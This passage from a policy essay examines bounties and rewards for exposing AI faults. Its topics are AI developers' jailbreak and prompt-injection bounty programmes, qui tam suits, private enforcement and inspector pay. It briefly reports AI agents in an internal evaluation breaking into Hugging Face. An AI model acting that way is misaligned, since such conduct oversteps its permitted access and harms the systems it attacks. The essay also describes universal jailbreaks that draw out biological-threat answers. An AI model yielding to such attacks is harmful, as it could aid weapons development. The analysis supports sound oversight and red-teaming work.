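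OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through separate biology bounties, which reward a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a range of harmful questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) required the jailbreak to produce answers to all ten of the company's test questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five but covered one model in one product, and offered $25,000 only to the first person to succeed. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the biology bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

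Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed information about biological threats. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a Google programme that covers attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of models and similar abuse, but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems. The programme's top reward is $20,000 according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, but $30,000 according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

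| Programme | Main scope | What a claim must show | Maximum | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Harmful acts by agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account controls | A repeatable fault with a clear fix; hijacked agents must fail at least 50 percent of the time | $7,500 | The public |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Success on OpenAI's own biosafety challenge | $50,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
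| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Detailed, accurate answers to Anthropic's questions, by its own grading | $35,000 | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Attacks on accounts, data, models and services | An attack that Google's reward panel accepts | $20,000 or $30,000 | The public |

An engineer who knows that her company skipped a required safety test could not claim a bounty under these rules, because they cover faults in products rather than lapses in a developer's conduct. A report about the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July would probably have been out of scope too, because OpenAI was running them in an internal evaluation and its programme covers active products. Outsiders also could not have seen the agents' messages.

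Scope and price also affect which faults people look for when they have the skills to find several kinds. Suppose a researcher thinks that a month's work would give her a 5 percent chance of earning the top reward in either of OpenAI's public programmes. Before bonuses, the work would be worth $5,000 on average if she looked for security flaws and $375 if she looked for safety flaws. If she looked for a jailbreak unrelated to biology, she would expect to earn nothing. She may still look for one out of curiosity or concern, but a professional who needs the income will probably choose security flaws.

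Researchers can still report many of the excluded faults without payment. Google directs them to a feedback button in its products, which Google says records the context and model version its safety staff need to diagnose a fault. That explanation is reasonable, since fixing such faults often means retraining a model rather than correcting a line of code. But nobody outside Google can count these reports or see what Google does with them.

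Twitter tried a much wider scope. In *Introducing Twitter's first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), Twitter's Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams invited the public to look for harms in the program that the company had used to crop photographs. Twitter published the code and let entrants choose which harms to investigate. Its own researchers had compared how the program treated people by race and gender, and the wide scope let entrants find biases that this comparison had not covered. The winner, who received $3,500, showed that the program also favoured faces that looked slim and young, and another prize-winning entry showed that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. But Twitter had already begun to crop fewer photographs automatically, so it risked less by inviting criticism than a developer would with its main product.

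### Reproducing and grading a fault

OpenAI accepts a report of prompt injection or data theft only if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold makes it easier to reject flukes, and engineers can more easily confirm that they have fixed a frequent fault. But it is a poor measure of danger, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 30 percent of the time would fall below the threshold, yet someone who tried it five times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

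*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that a terrorist group may need a jailbreak to work only once. It also notes that OpenAI accepts less reliable attacks if their impact is high, although the researcher must prove that the result was not a fluke. This exception helps, but it leaves much to OpenAI's judgement.

The number of attempts also matters. If an attack works 60 percent of the time and a company tries it ten times, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed in fewer than half of the attempts. A company that stopped after such a test would reject a valid report. OpenAI's announcement does not set the number of attempts in advance. Its threshold should also depend on the harm, so that a rare failure with catastrophic results could qualify but a rare nuisance would not.

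Severity is harder to measure, and the developers keep wide discretion over it. Anthropic uses an internal grading scale to decide, under its "sole criteria and discretion", which jailbreaks reveal enough harmful information. Keeping parts of that scale private may be justified, since it could show applicants which biological details are most useful. But a rejected participant can't tell whether Anthropic applied the scale consistently.

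A developer can also reject a true report because it already knew about the fault. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI before its current programme, paid nothing for known issues. In its separate security bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first report of a fault, and only once for several faults with the same cause. In May 2026 it warned that it would probably treat certain reports about its Claude Code programming tool as duplicates while it prepared a broader fix. These rules avoid wasting money on the same discovery twice, but researchers have to take the developer's word that it knew first. The developer could settle most disputes by giving an outsider a dated, sealed list of known faults.

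### Confidentiality

Participants in Anthropic's model safety programme may reveal that it exists and that they take part. Without Anthropic's permission, they may not reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has resolved. Anthropic may publish anything they submit. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 biology bounty covered all prompts, model responses, findings and communications. Communications presumably include any message rejecting a claim, so a researcher who thought the rejection unfair could not publish that message.

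Keeping jailbreak methods secret is easy to defend when they could help someone make a biological weapon, but that does not justify hiding how many methods worked, how serious they were or whether the developer has fixed the faults they exploit. A permanent ban on publishing these facts makes a bounty resemble a private settlement with an informant, even if the developer's main aim is to find and fix faults. The SEC's rule against impeding informants gives only limited protection, because most jailbreaks have nothing to do with securities law.

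Anthropic's rules for security flaws are less restrictive. The company supports researchers' right to publish and asks them to coordinate the timing, but they must wait for its written confirmation, for which the policy sets no deadline. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Anthropic makes no such promise in its model safety programme, so a participant who found that a jailbreak also worked on a competitor's model would apparently need Anthropic's permission to warn the competitor.

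### When nobody claims the bounty

A bounty may go unclaimed because the system is safe, because too few people looked, because they looked for the wrong thing, or because the developer rejected what they found. In an early test of its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, Anthropic invited outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, and 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. A method counted as a success only if it produced detailed answers to all ten questions, even though nine answers could be enough for an attacker.

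A flaw can go unnoticed even when 183 people are testing a system. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of finding it, the chance that none did would be 16 percent. If half of those who found it kept it to themselves, the chance that nobody reported it would be 40 percent. Testers also share ideas and tend to try similar things, so the true chance of missing an unusual flaw is probably higher.

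The small number of rewards from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is ambiguous in the same way. DIGIT counted two in the programme's first few days, averaging $500. The security programme had paid 417, but it was much older. By the time *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* appeared, the safety programme had paid six rewards, and its recent average was $250, the minimum. The critique considers robust systems the most likely explanation, but adds that few people may know about the programme or that OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly to save money. It could not establish which explanation is correct because OpenAI does not publish which reports it rejects or why.

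An unclaimed bounty would be better evidence of safety if the developer also published how many people took part, how long they spent, which version they tested and what would have counted as success.

### The 2023 proposal and what developers have tried since

In *AI Safety Bounties*, written in the first half of 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities made a detailed case for paying outsiders to find dangerous behaviour in AI systems. It thought bounties would mainly produce striking examples of danger for policymakers, identify talented testers and back up professional audits, rather than uncover many new kinds of fault. Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, told Rethink Priorities that one of the largest benefits was avoiding the bad incentives of other kinds of testing, such as tests by a developer's own salaried staff. He has a point, but a developer that judges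 its own bounty still has a conflict of interest, because it decides which findings count.

The evidence available in 2023 was not very encouraging. In 2022, OpenAI held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT, which attracted 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits for OpenAI's services. One researcher thought that none of the entries told OpenAI's staff anything valuable, and mainly blamed the contest's design. OpenAI did not publish the entries, so outsiders could not judge their value.

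Rethink Priorities estimated that a trial would cost between $50,000 and $500,000 and take between one and six months of a manager's time. It recommended three kinds of programme:

- An independent organisation or government defines dangerous behaviour and pays members of the public who can produce it in publicly available models. Rewards could reach $1 million.
- A developer invites the public to report faults and asks a panel of experts to decide which deserve payment, up to $10,000 each.
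- A developer gives trusted testers extra access to a private system and pays up to $100,000 for a finding.

It preferred the first and expected a well-funded trial to cost up to $500,000 and take four months. A single top reward would cost twice that, so the organiser would need to offer much smaller rewards or find a sponsor willing to cover a large claim.

Developers have since tried versions of the other two proposals. OpenAI's and Google's public programmes resemble the second but have much narrower criteria. The private biology bounties resemble the third, and in 2025 Anthropic ran one on safeguards it had not yet deployed. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all judge the claims themselves, so their programmes lack the independence that made the first proposal attractive.

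The risks that Rethink Priorities identified have become more serious. It warned that bounties could keep examples of danger out of public view, because people who would have tested models anyway might accept money and stay silent. The confidentiality terms for biology bounties now make that possible. It also warned that testers might leak sensitive information or cause a model to do something extremely harmful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, which makes this warning much more credible than it was in 2023. Rethink Priorities recommended reviewing these risks every year and ending bounties if they became too dangerous. An outside organisation should take part in the reviews, because a developer might otherwise cite danger to end a programme that had become embarrassing.

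### Checking the developer's decisions

Outside judges would remove the most obvious conflict. They could rerun each test, grade the fault on a scale they had set in advance and explain their decision. They would need access to the developer's models and to hazardous biological information, so few organisations could do the work. Judges who relied on the developer for their next contract would have the same conflict as an auditor it pays. They also could not help with faults that the developer had excluded unless they could widen the bounty's scope.

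A developer that judges reports itself could still publish how many it received, rejected, downgraded and paid for. A high rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret, because the company might have received a flood of machine-written reports or dismissed good ones. An outsider could learn more by reading a random sample of the rejected reports. If 5 percent of the rejections were mistakes, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one mistake.

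Participants also need a way to appeal. An SEC whistleblower can challenge the denial of an award in federal court, but someone whose claim Anthropic rejects depends on Anthropic's discretion. An appeal to the outside judges would be worthwhile for a $50,000 bounty but would cost more than a $250 one. The judges could therefore hear appeals about serious faults and check a sample of the smaller cases.

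A disclosure deadline would prevent a developer from hiding a fault by never finishing its review. Security researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That works less well for AI because, as Rethink Priorities notes, faults in a model are harder to fix quickly. After the deadline, a participant could publish that the fault existed, how serious it was and whether the developer had fixed it, but keep the method secret while it remained dangerous. Even this could attract attackers, though it seems better than letting the developer postpone publication indefinitely.

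The financial conflict is the easiest to address. If several developers paid into a common fund according to their size, rejecting a claim would save each of them little. But they would still care about their reputations, and if they managed the fund together, they would share an interest in finding few problems. An independent organisation should manage it, and contributions should be compulsory or at least hard to withdraw after an unfavourable finding.

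Researchers may also fear a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts if they test a model without permission. Many companies offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise in its security policy but decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. A developer's promise also cannot bind prosecutors, or another company whose systems the researcher happens to affect. Legislation could fill some of these gaps by protecting careful research whether or not the developer approves.

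*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes combining safe harbours with broader programmes for reporting flaws. It also recommends standard report forms and a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw may affect. Such a system would be especially valuable for jailbreaks that work on several developers' models, because one developer may have no reason to warn its competitors. A coordinating organisation could tell all the affected developers without telling the public, as long as the bounty's confidentiality terms allowed the finder to report to that organisation.

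## Deciding whether private claimants may bring cases themselves

When an engineer sends a tip to the SEC, officials decide whether to investigate, whom to accuse and what settlement to accept. Under private enforcement, she makes those choices herself and keeps part of any money recovered. She may pursue the richest developer rather than the most dangerous one, or accept a settlement that pays her well without changing the developer's conduct. But she can also act when the regulator is short of staff or reluctant to offend the company.

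### Suing on the government's behalf

If the engineer's company sold its model to a federal agency and lied about running the missing test, it would owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, plus a penalty for each violation. She could bring a qui tam suit to recover that money in the government's name. Two appeals-court rulings set out the procedure: Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, and Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C*.

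1. She files her complaint under seal, so only the court and the government see it. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and a judge can extend it for good cause.
2. The government investigates and decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, it takes primary responsibility for the case. If it declines, she can continue alone.
3. A government that has declined can still join later for good cause, and can then ask the court to dismiss the suit over her objection. She is entitled to a hearing, but the court must give the government "substantial deference" and agree in all but the most exceptional cases.
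4. If the suit succeeds, she receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds when the government has taken it over and 25 to 30 percent when it has not, plus reasonable legal costs, according to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025).

On a $20 million recovery, she would earn $3 million to $5 million with the government's help and $5 million to $6 million without it. The Act also stops her from dropping the suit unless the court and the Attorney General consent in writing. This makes it harder for the company to buy her silence once she has filed, but it doesn't prevent a secret payment before she files.

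Willett's ruling shows how much control the government keeps. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She reported breaches of the trial's rules to her supervisors and then to the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia fired her the same day she contacted the agency. She filed a qui tam suit in January 2021. The government declined to join it but later stepped in to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in November 2026.

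The government's power to dismiss protects companies from bad suits, and Jackson's may well have been weak, since the trial court had already thrown out an earlier version. But the government had agreed to buy 100 million doses of the vaccine, so it was not a neutral judge of whether the suit should continue. A government in that position can use the power to end a suit that would embarrass it. The same problem could arise if a federal agency depended on a developer's model and an engineer alleged that the developer had lied about testing it.

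Private claimants filed a record 1,297 suits under the Act in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. Jones Day's *False Claims Act Recoveries Reach Record $6.8 Billion in Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) points out that the totals include about $2.8 billion from three verdicts under appeal, so the government may never receive that money. The pending appeals may explain why informants' awards for the year came to only about $330 million, or 6 percent of qui tam recoveries, according to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026).

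In 1991, suits that the government declined to join produced only $69,500 of the $70.5 million in qui tam recoveries, according to the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics*. In fiscal 2025 they produced $2.29 billion, or about 43 percent, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers. One or two huge verdicts can dominate a single year, but the government's refusal to join is still poor evidence that a claim is worthless, which is the best argument for letting claimants proceed alone.

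### The constitutional challenge

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it had submitted false diagnosis codes to Medicare. In September 2024, federal judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the case and became the first judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. Mizelle reasoned that Zafirov was exercising the powers of a federal officer, because she chose whom to sue and on what theory, and that the Constitution requires the President to appoint such officers.

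The appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. Branch applied a Supreme Court test under which an officer must hold a "continuing" position and exercise significant authority. A qui tam claimant's role ends with her case and can't pass to anyone else, and she gets a single payment if she wins. Branch compared her to a surgeon in a nineteenth-century case who was paid a fee to examine pension applicants as the need arose. Because the claimant held no continuing position, the court did not decide how significant her authority was.

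After the ruling, the trial court still has to consider whether the President has too little control over claimants to ensure that they carry out the law faithfully, and whether only the President may hold the power to enforce it. Holland & Knight (2026) gives 30 November as the deadline for asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. Whether or not the defendants met it, the dispute is likely to return. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* describes similar challenges in two other appeals courts, one of which heard argument in March. Willett also wrote separately in Jackson's case to express doubts that the Act is constitutional, according to the blog post *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (2026), on A Plebe's Site.

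Five appeals courts have rejected the argument that the qui tam provisions violate the Appointments Clause, so qui tam suits continue. A legislature that wanted similar suits over AI safety would still be wise to give the government a strong power to dismiss them, because the remaining challenges concern the President's control over the suits. A statute that gave him less control would be easier to attack.

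### Too much enforcement or too little

A private claimant who cares only about money sues when qR > K, where q is her chance of winning, R is her award and K is the cost of the case. Suing benefits society when the harm that the case would prevent is worth more than K, but nothing ensures that she will sue in exactly those cases.

William Landes and Richard Posner argued in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1975) that private enforcers who keep the whole fine will tend to enforce too much. Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm. A public authority can deter it cheaply by catching one violator in 20 and fining him $20 million, which makes the expected fine $1 million. But if the $20 million goes to whoever proves the violation, many people will look for violators. If they catch half of them, the expected fine rises to $10 million, ten times the harm, and companies will avoid useful work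 that comes close to breaking the rule. The authority could lower the fine, but that would also lower the enforcers' pay, and the right amount for punishing violators is usually wrong for paying enforcers.

Landes and Posner also observed that public officials ignore many trivial breaches, which softens overly broad laws. Private enforcers have no reason to do the same if a trivial breach pays as much as a serious one.

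A. Mitchell Polinsky replied in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1980) that private enforcers may also enforce too little. They must cover their costs out of fines, but a public authority can spend more than it collects if preventing the harm is worth the expense. If proving a violation of California's SB 53 took $2 million of computing time and expert work, the $1 million maximum fine would not cover the cost, even if the case would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

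A single law can lead private claimants to bring too many cases that are cheap to prove, such as a safety report published a week late, and too few that require expensive tests. Paying the claimant only part of the fine reduces the first problem but worsens the second, and it lets the company buy her silence for less than the full fine.

### Idling trucks and warning labels

New York City pays people who film trucks idling illegally. The limit is three minutes, or one minute next to a school. If the city brings a case based on a video, the person who filmed it receives 25 percent of the fine, which is $87.50 on a basic fine of $350. If the city does not act and that person brings the case, they can receive 50 percent, or $175. Someone with ten successful complaints a week at the lower rate would earn $43,750 over 50 weeks.

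The reward turned a rule that officials had largely ignored into one that some residents enforce almost as a job, as Landes and Posner would expect. That doesn't mean the city now has too much enforcement, since exhaust fumes are harmful and the earlier level may have been far too low. Polinsky's point applies to places where complainants don't go. A person who films four violations an hour in a busy commercial district can earn $350 an hour. On a quiet street with one violation every four hours, she would earn about $22 an hour, even if the truck there stops beneath the window of a child with asthma.

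The incentive to lie has little effect because the rule is simple. A time-stamped video shows the vehicle, the place and how long the engine ran, and a city tribunal that receives no share of the fine decides the case. Few claims about unsafe AI would be as easy to check. The nearest equivalents are probably claims that a document is missing, such as a safety framework that a developer should have published by a certain date.

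Violations are harder to judge under California's Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The penalty can reach $2,500 per violation per day. A private person can sue after giving 60 days' notice if no public prosecutor takes up the case, and keeps 25 percent of any penalty. The business has to prove that the exposure is low enough to need no warning, which can cost more than settling.

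Legal fees matter more than the claimant's 25 percent share of the penalty. Suppose a company settles for $40,000, with $4,000 as a penalty and $36,000 for the claimant's lawyers. The claimant gets $1,000 of the penalty and the state gets $3,000. The Attorney General's yearly summaries have regularly shown that fees and costs take more than half of all settlement money. A legislature could therefore halve the claimant's share of the penalty without making these suits much less attractive to the lawyers who bring them.

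Some of the suits have done good, for example by making companies take lead out of products. But businesses also put warnings on things that pose very little risk, because a label costs less than a lawsuit. People then learn to ignore the warnings. If an AI law let private claimants sue over any inadequate warning, developers would probably attach long lists of dangers to every model, and users would have trouble finding the important ones.

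California has added controls over the years. A claimant must certify that she consulted someone with relevant expertise who reviewed the evidence of exposure. Once a suit is under way, a court must approve any settlement and find that the penalty and legal fees are reasonable, and the Attorney General can object. Parties who settle before anyone files a suit must report the terms but don't need a judge's approval, even though these are the cases where a company has most reason to pay a doubtful claimant to drop the claim.

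### Fine-insured bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson goes much further and proposes replacing police and prosecutors with private bounty hunters. Fines would replace nearly all prison sentences, everyone would have to hold insurance to cover them, and anyone who convinced a court of an offender's guilt would collect a bounty. Hanson's main aim is to stop officials from protecting one another. Many competing hunters could earn a bounty by exposing a corrupt hunter, so few could count on the others to keep quiet.

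The website Extinction Bounties proposes using fine-insured bounties to enforce bans on dangerous AI development. For example, the bounties could apply if the law required a licence to train a model above a certain size and a company secretly trained one without it.

The first step is detecting the training run, which an employee, a supplier of computing power or a professional investigator might do. Hanson would increase the bounty with the time since the offence, so that easy cases cost little and hard ones still attract effort. But this would reward waiting, as an award that grows with the fine does, and waiting is dangerous if the model is already running.

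The hunter then has to prove the case in court. In an earlier Overcoming Bias post, *Expand Bounty Hunting*, Hanson suggested using prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as estimates of probability. The first hunter whose estimated chance of success passed a threshold would gain the right to prosecute, and the bounty would stop rising. This would prevent several hunters from suing over the same offence. In an AI case, though, traders would need to know something about confidential evidence, and a company facing a large fine might bet against the hunter to push the price down.

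If the court convicts, it imposes a fine. Overcoming Bias' *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* calculates the fine by dividing the harm from one more offence by the chance of catching it, then adding the cost of enforcement. An illegal training run that did $10 million of expected harm and had a one in five chance of detection would bring a fine of $50 million plus enforcement costs. That figure depends on the same guesswork as an award for avoided harm. No fine could compensate for a disaster that killed everyone, so the scheme has to work by deterrence.

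The insurer guarantees payment, because few start-ups could pay a $50 million fine. It would also set the premium, which would have to be at least $1 million a year if it saw a 2 percent annual chance of a fine, and $10 million at 20 percent. A developer that bought an unusual number of chips might have to pay more or let the insurer inspect its training records. In *Who Vouches For You?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes clients who accept travel restrictions or let the insurer read their emails in return for lower premiums. Such terms may be the most useful part of the proposal for AI, since an insurer has a reason to prevent the offence, whereas a hunter earns nothing unless it happens.

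Finally, the hunter receives the bounty. Its size relative to the fine is critical, and proponents of the AI version are inconsistent about it. Extinction Bounties' *Compare and Contrast* lists paying out "close to 100% of the fine" as an advantage over existing whistleblower awards, but *The Catches*, on the same site, gives an example with a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty.

### Objections to the bounties

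In that example, the hunter could sell her silence to the laboratory for any price between $10 million and $50 million, and both would gain. Hanson points out several obstacles to such a deal. The insurer can't be sure that another hunter won't find the same evidence, and the hunter might be bluffing, secretly recording the negotiation, or planning to come back for more money. He still concludes that where the fine is much larger than the bounty, the law should ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. A hunter who saw an offence coming could no longer sell the insurer a warning, so Hanson's ban would lose hunters' help in preventing offences, which is a serious loss when the offence involves dangerous AI.

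Paying the hunter the whole fine would give the company no reason to bribe the hunter, but would bring back the excessive enforcement that Landes and Posner described. It would also let a guilty company escape punishment by arranging for a friend to prosecute it and return the money.

Insurance makes such staging profitable even when the bounty is well below the fine. If the insurer pays the $50 million fine, a developer and a friendly hunter can share the $10 million bounty at the insurer's expense. To remove the profit, the developer would have to bear at least $10 million of the fine itself. Hanson leaves such terms to insurers and their clients. Insurers would have good reason to insist on them, but a small company may not have $10 million.

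Hunters might also accuse innocent developers. Proponents answer in *The Catches* that a hunter earns a bounty only if she proves her case, but she could still profit from a settlement. Suppose a false accusation has a 5 percent chance of producing a $50 million fine, and fighting it would cost $2 million. The developer's insurer expects to lose $4.5 million by going to court, so it would gain by settling for any smaller amount. A hunter who spent $200,000 preparing the accusation could make a large profit without proving anything. A ban on private deals would remove this profit if it also covered settlements of cases already filed.

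Hanson argues that insurers make the contest fairer, because neither side can threaten to outspend the other. An insurer that faces many claims might also refuse to settle weak ones to discourage others. Both arguments have some force, but he also suggests that competition among hunters might allow society to do without juries and lower the standard of proof. This seems a mistake for AI cases, because false accusations would be more valuable if courts convicted more easily.

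Hanson's proposal relies heavily on clear prohibitions. It doesn't change how society decides which acts are crimes, and it leaves judges as almost the only people with discretion. That works for an offence such as parking in front of a fire hydrant. But under a ban on "reckless AI development", a judge would have to decide what counted as reckless after the developer had acted, with $50 million at stake. Today an official can quietly decline to prosecute a harmless breach of a badly written rule. Hanson sees the loss of that discretion as an advantage, because officials also use it to protect their friends, but it would let private claimants profit from any drafting mistake.

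*The Catches* concedes that vague rules would discourage legitimate research. A safety researcher may need to build a model that deceives people to learn how to detect deception. Even if she were confident that a court would acquit her, an insurer might refuse to cover her, and under this system she could not work without insurance. A university laboratory would suffer more than a large company, which could spread the premium over its revenue. The proponents call for careful drafting and a balance between deterrence and research. A legislature could define the offence in measurable terms, such as training above a stated amount of computing power without a licence, and let researchers obtain a binding ruling before they start. It would then have to revise the threshold as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

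### Matching public controls to distortions

| Distortion | Public control that helps most | What the control misses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or trivial suits | A power for the authority to take over or dismiss a case, with published reasons | The authority may protect a developer it depends on |
| Settlements that pay the claimant but leave the danger in place | Court approval of the terms and legal fees, after hearing the authority | Deals made before anyone files |
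| Selling silence | A ban on secret deals, and rewards open to several possible claimants | A violation that only one person knows about |
| Neglect of cases that cost more than they pay | Public investigators with their own budget | Violations that no investigator hears about |
| Suits over vague rules | Narrow, measurable duties and advance rulings | Dangers that the drafters did not foresee |

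The government's power to dismiss private cases does the most to limit excessive enforcement, but it also needs a check. In Jackson's case, the court had to defer to a government that had bought the product. An AI law could give the decision to an office that neither buys models nor promotes the industry, and require a judge to examine the office's reasons more closely if the developer was a government supplier.

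A court should have to approve any agreement in which a claimant takes money to drop an accusation, even if she has not filed it. Otherwise, developers and claimants would settle before filing to avoid the judge. The court should also check that the developer has corrected the fault, because neither party has a financial reason to insist on a correction.

For unsafe AI, private suits seem most useful as a fallback. The engineer would first report to the authority, which could act immediately in an emergency. If it did nothing within a fixed period, such as the 60 days that Proposition 65 allows, she could sue over a short list of failures that records can prove, including skipping a required test or not reporting an incident. Adding a vague charge of recklessness would not increase her award. Fine-insured bounties would be a poor way to begin, but a legislature could require the insurance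 without using bounty hunters. Insurers would then have a reason to look for missing tests before anyone sued.

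## Paying investigators, inspectors and auditors

An engineer who reports a missing safety test usually comes across it while doing her job, but an inspector has to go looking for such problems. The search takes time, computing power and access to the developer's models, and someone has to cover those costs even when the inspector finds nothing. How the inspector is paid can affect how hard she looks as well as what she reports.

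Suppose an authority wants to know whether the engineer's company ran the required test, and an inspector would charge $100,000 to find out. One option is to pay her only if she finds a violation. Alternatively, the company could hire and pay her, or all developers could contribute to a common pool that pays her a fixed fee. The authority could also use a vigilant payment, a fee that an inspector receives whether or not she finds a violation, but loses if she missed one she should have caught.

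| Form of payment | She reports a violation | She correctly reports none | She misses a violation that later comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per finding | $100,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Fee from the inspected company | $100,000, but perhaps no further work | $100,000, and probably further work | $100,000, and perhaps further work |
| Fixed fee from a common pool | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
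| Vigilant payment | $100,000 | $100,000 | Nothing |

An inspector who is paid per finding has a reason to find violations, while one who is paid by the company she inspects has a reason to overlook them. A fixed fee from a pool removes both incentives but pays careless and careful inspectors the same. Tying pay to vigilance would correct that weakness if someone discovers the violations that inspectors miss.

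### Officials who kept a share of the penalty

American governments once paid many officials according to what they found or whom they caught. According to a review by Ariens (2014), *Against the Profit Motive*, by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, traces the move to salaries between 1780 and 1940 in areas including criminal prosecution, naval bounties and land titles.

In the early United States, customs officers enforced tariffs mildly, and merchants complied "willingly if loosely". Republican politicians who later wanted more revenue from high tariffs relied on moieties, which gave officers a share of the penalties merchants paid. According to a Cato Institute review of Parrillo's book, revenue rose as officers hunted for every possible infraction, but merchants stopped trusting them and put more effort into evasion.

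The reviewer dislikes the growth of government and may judge the earlier arrangement too favorably, since merchants who complied loosely presumably paid less than they owed. Some of the later penalties must have punished real fraud. The rise in revenue can't show how many did, because an officer who keeps a share can gain as much from a clerk's mistake on a valuable shipment as from deliberate smuggling.

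By 1874 Congress also faced a scandal over John Sanborn, a private contractor whom the Treasury had allowed to keep half of the overdue taxes he recovered. He collected about $427,000, much of which salaried officials would probably have collected anyway. On 22 June 1874 Congress passed a law that, according to the court in *United States v. Auffmordt and Another*, covered the whole field of customs fraud. Historical notes in the US Code (2015) trace today's ban on officers sharing in informers' money to a section of that law, which made an exception for smuggling. Under the current ban, anyone who pays an officer part of such an award can sue to get it back.

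Parrillo explains the change by arguing that fear of punishment is rarely enough to make people obey. They also have to regard officials as reasonable, which is difficult when the officials profit from every penalty. An AI regulator depends on the same cooperation, because a developer's staff know about many faults long before an outsider could find them. Staff would probably volunteer much less to an inspector who was paid for each fault.

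Payment per finding can also direct attention to the wrong offences. Police in Birmingham, Alabama, were once paid partly by the number of arrests they made, and they arrested many Black workers for gambling and similar minor offences. These arrests were easy and paid as much as arrests for serious crimes, so the officers had no need to invent offences. Workers left for places where the police were less likely to harass them, and employers eventually got the payments stopped.

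Salaried officials can still act out of self-interest. The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that American prosecutors no longer earn a fee for each conviction, but that some pursue prominent cases to help them win higher office. A salaried investigator might likewise prefer a case against a famous AI company to one against an obscure company with a more dangerous model.

### Agencies that keep what they seize

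American police officers now earn salaries, but many states let police agencies keep some or all of the cash and property they seize on the grounds that it is connected to crime. The money goes to the agency's budget, so officers gain only indirectly.

Katherine Baicker and Mireille Jacobson studied these forfeiture rules in *Finders Keepers* (2007). They found that local governments took back a significant part of the money by cutting their other spending on the police, and that police responded to what they could keep after those cuts. If a state lets an agency keep 80 cents of every dollar it seizes and the county then cuts the agency's budget by 50 cents, the agency gains only 30 cents. A rule that lets an agency keep the fines it collects may therefore add less to its budget than the amount of those fines, while still giving the people it investigates a reason to distrust it.

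*To Serve and Collect* (Michael Makowsky, Thomas Stratmann and Alex Tabarrok, 2019) found that where police agencies could more easily keep forfeited property, arrests of Black and Hispanic people for drug offences and drunk driving rose when local governments ran deficits, but arrests of white people for the same offences did not. Changes in crime alone cannot easily explain this pattern, since there is no obvious reason for a budget deficit to increase offending in only some groups.

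Even if the police had good evidence in every case, they may have chosen their cases for the money, and an AI authority whose budget grew with its fines could do the same. Sending fines to the treasury, or to an award fund that the investigators cannot spend, would remove that incentive with little downside.

### Medicare's contingency-fee auditors

The best case for paying per finding comes from Medicare, the American health programme for older people. It hires private companies, called recovery audit contractors, to look for improper payments to hospitals and other providers. They work for a contingency fee, usually 9 to 12.5 percent of the money they recover.

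Maggie Shi's 2024 paper *Monitoring for Waste* estimates that every dollar Medicare spent on this monitoring saved the government between $24 and $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing because they expected an audit, rather than from money the contractors recovered. Shi found no evidence that patients who went without this care became less healthy, so much of it was probably unnecessary. Hospitals spent more on administration, mostly at the start, and part of that spending went on software for judging whether a patient needed treatment.

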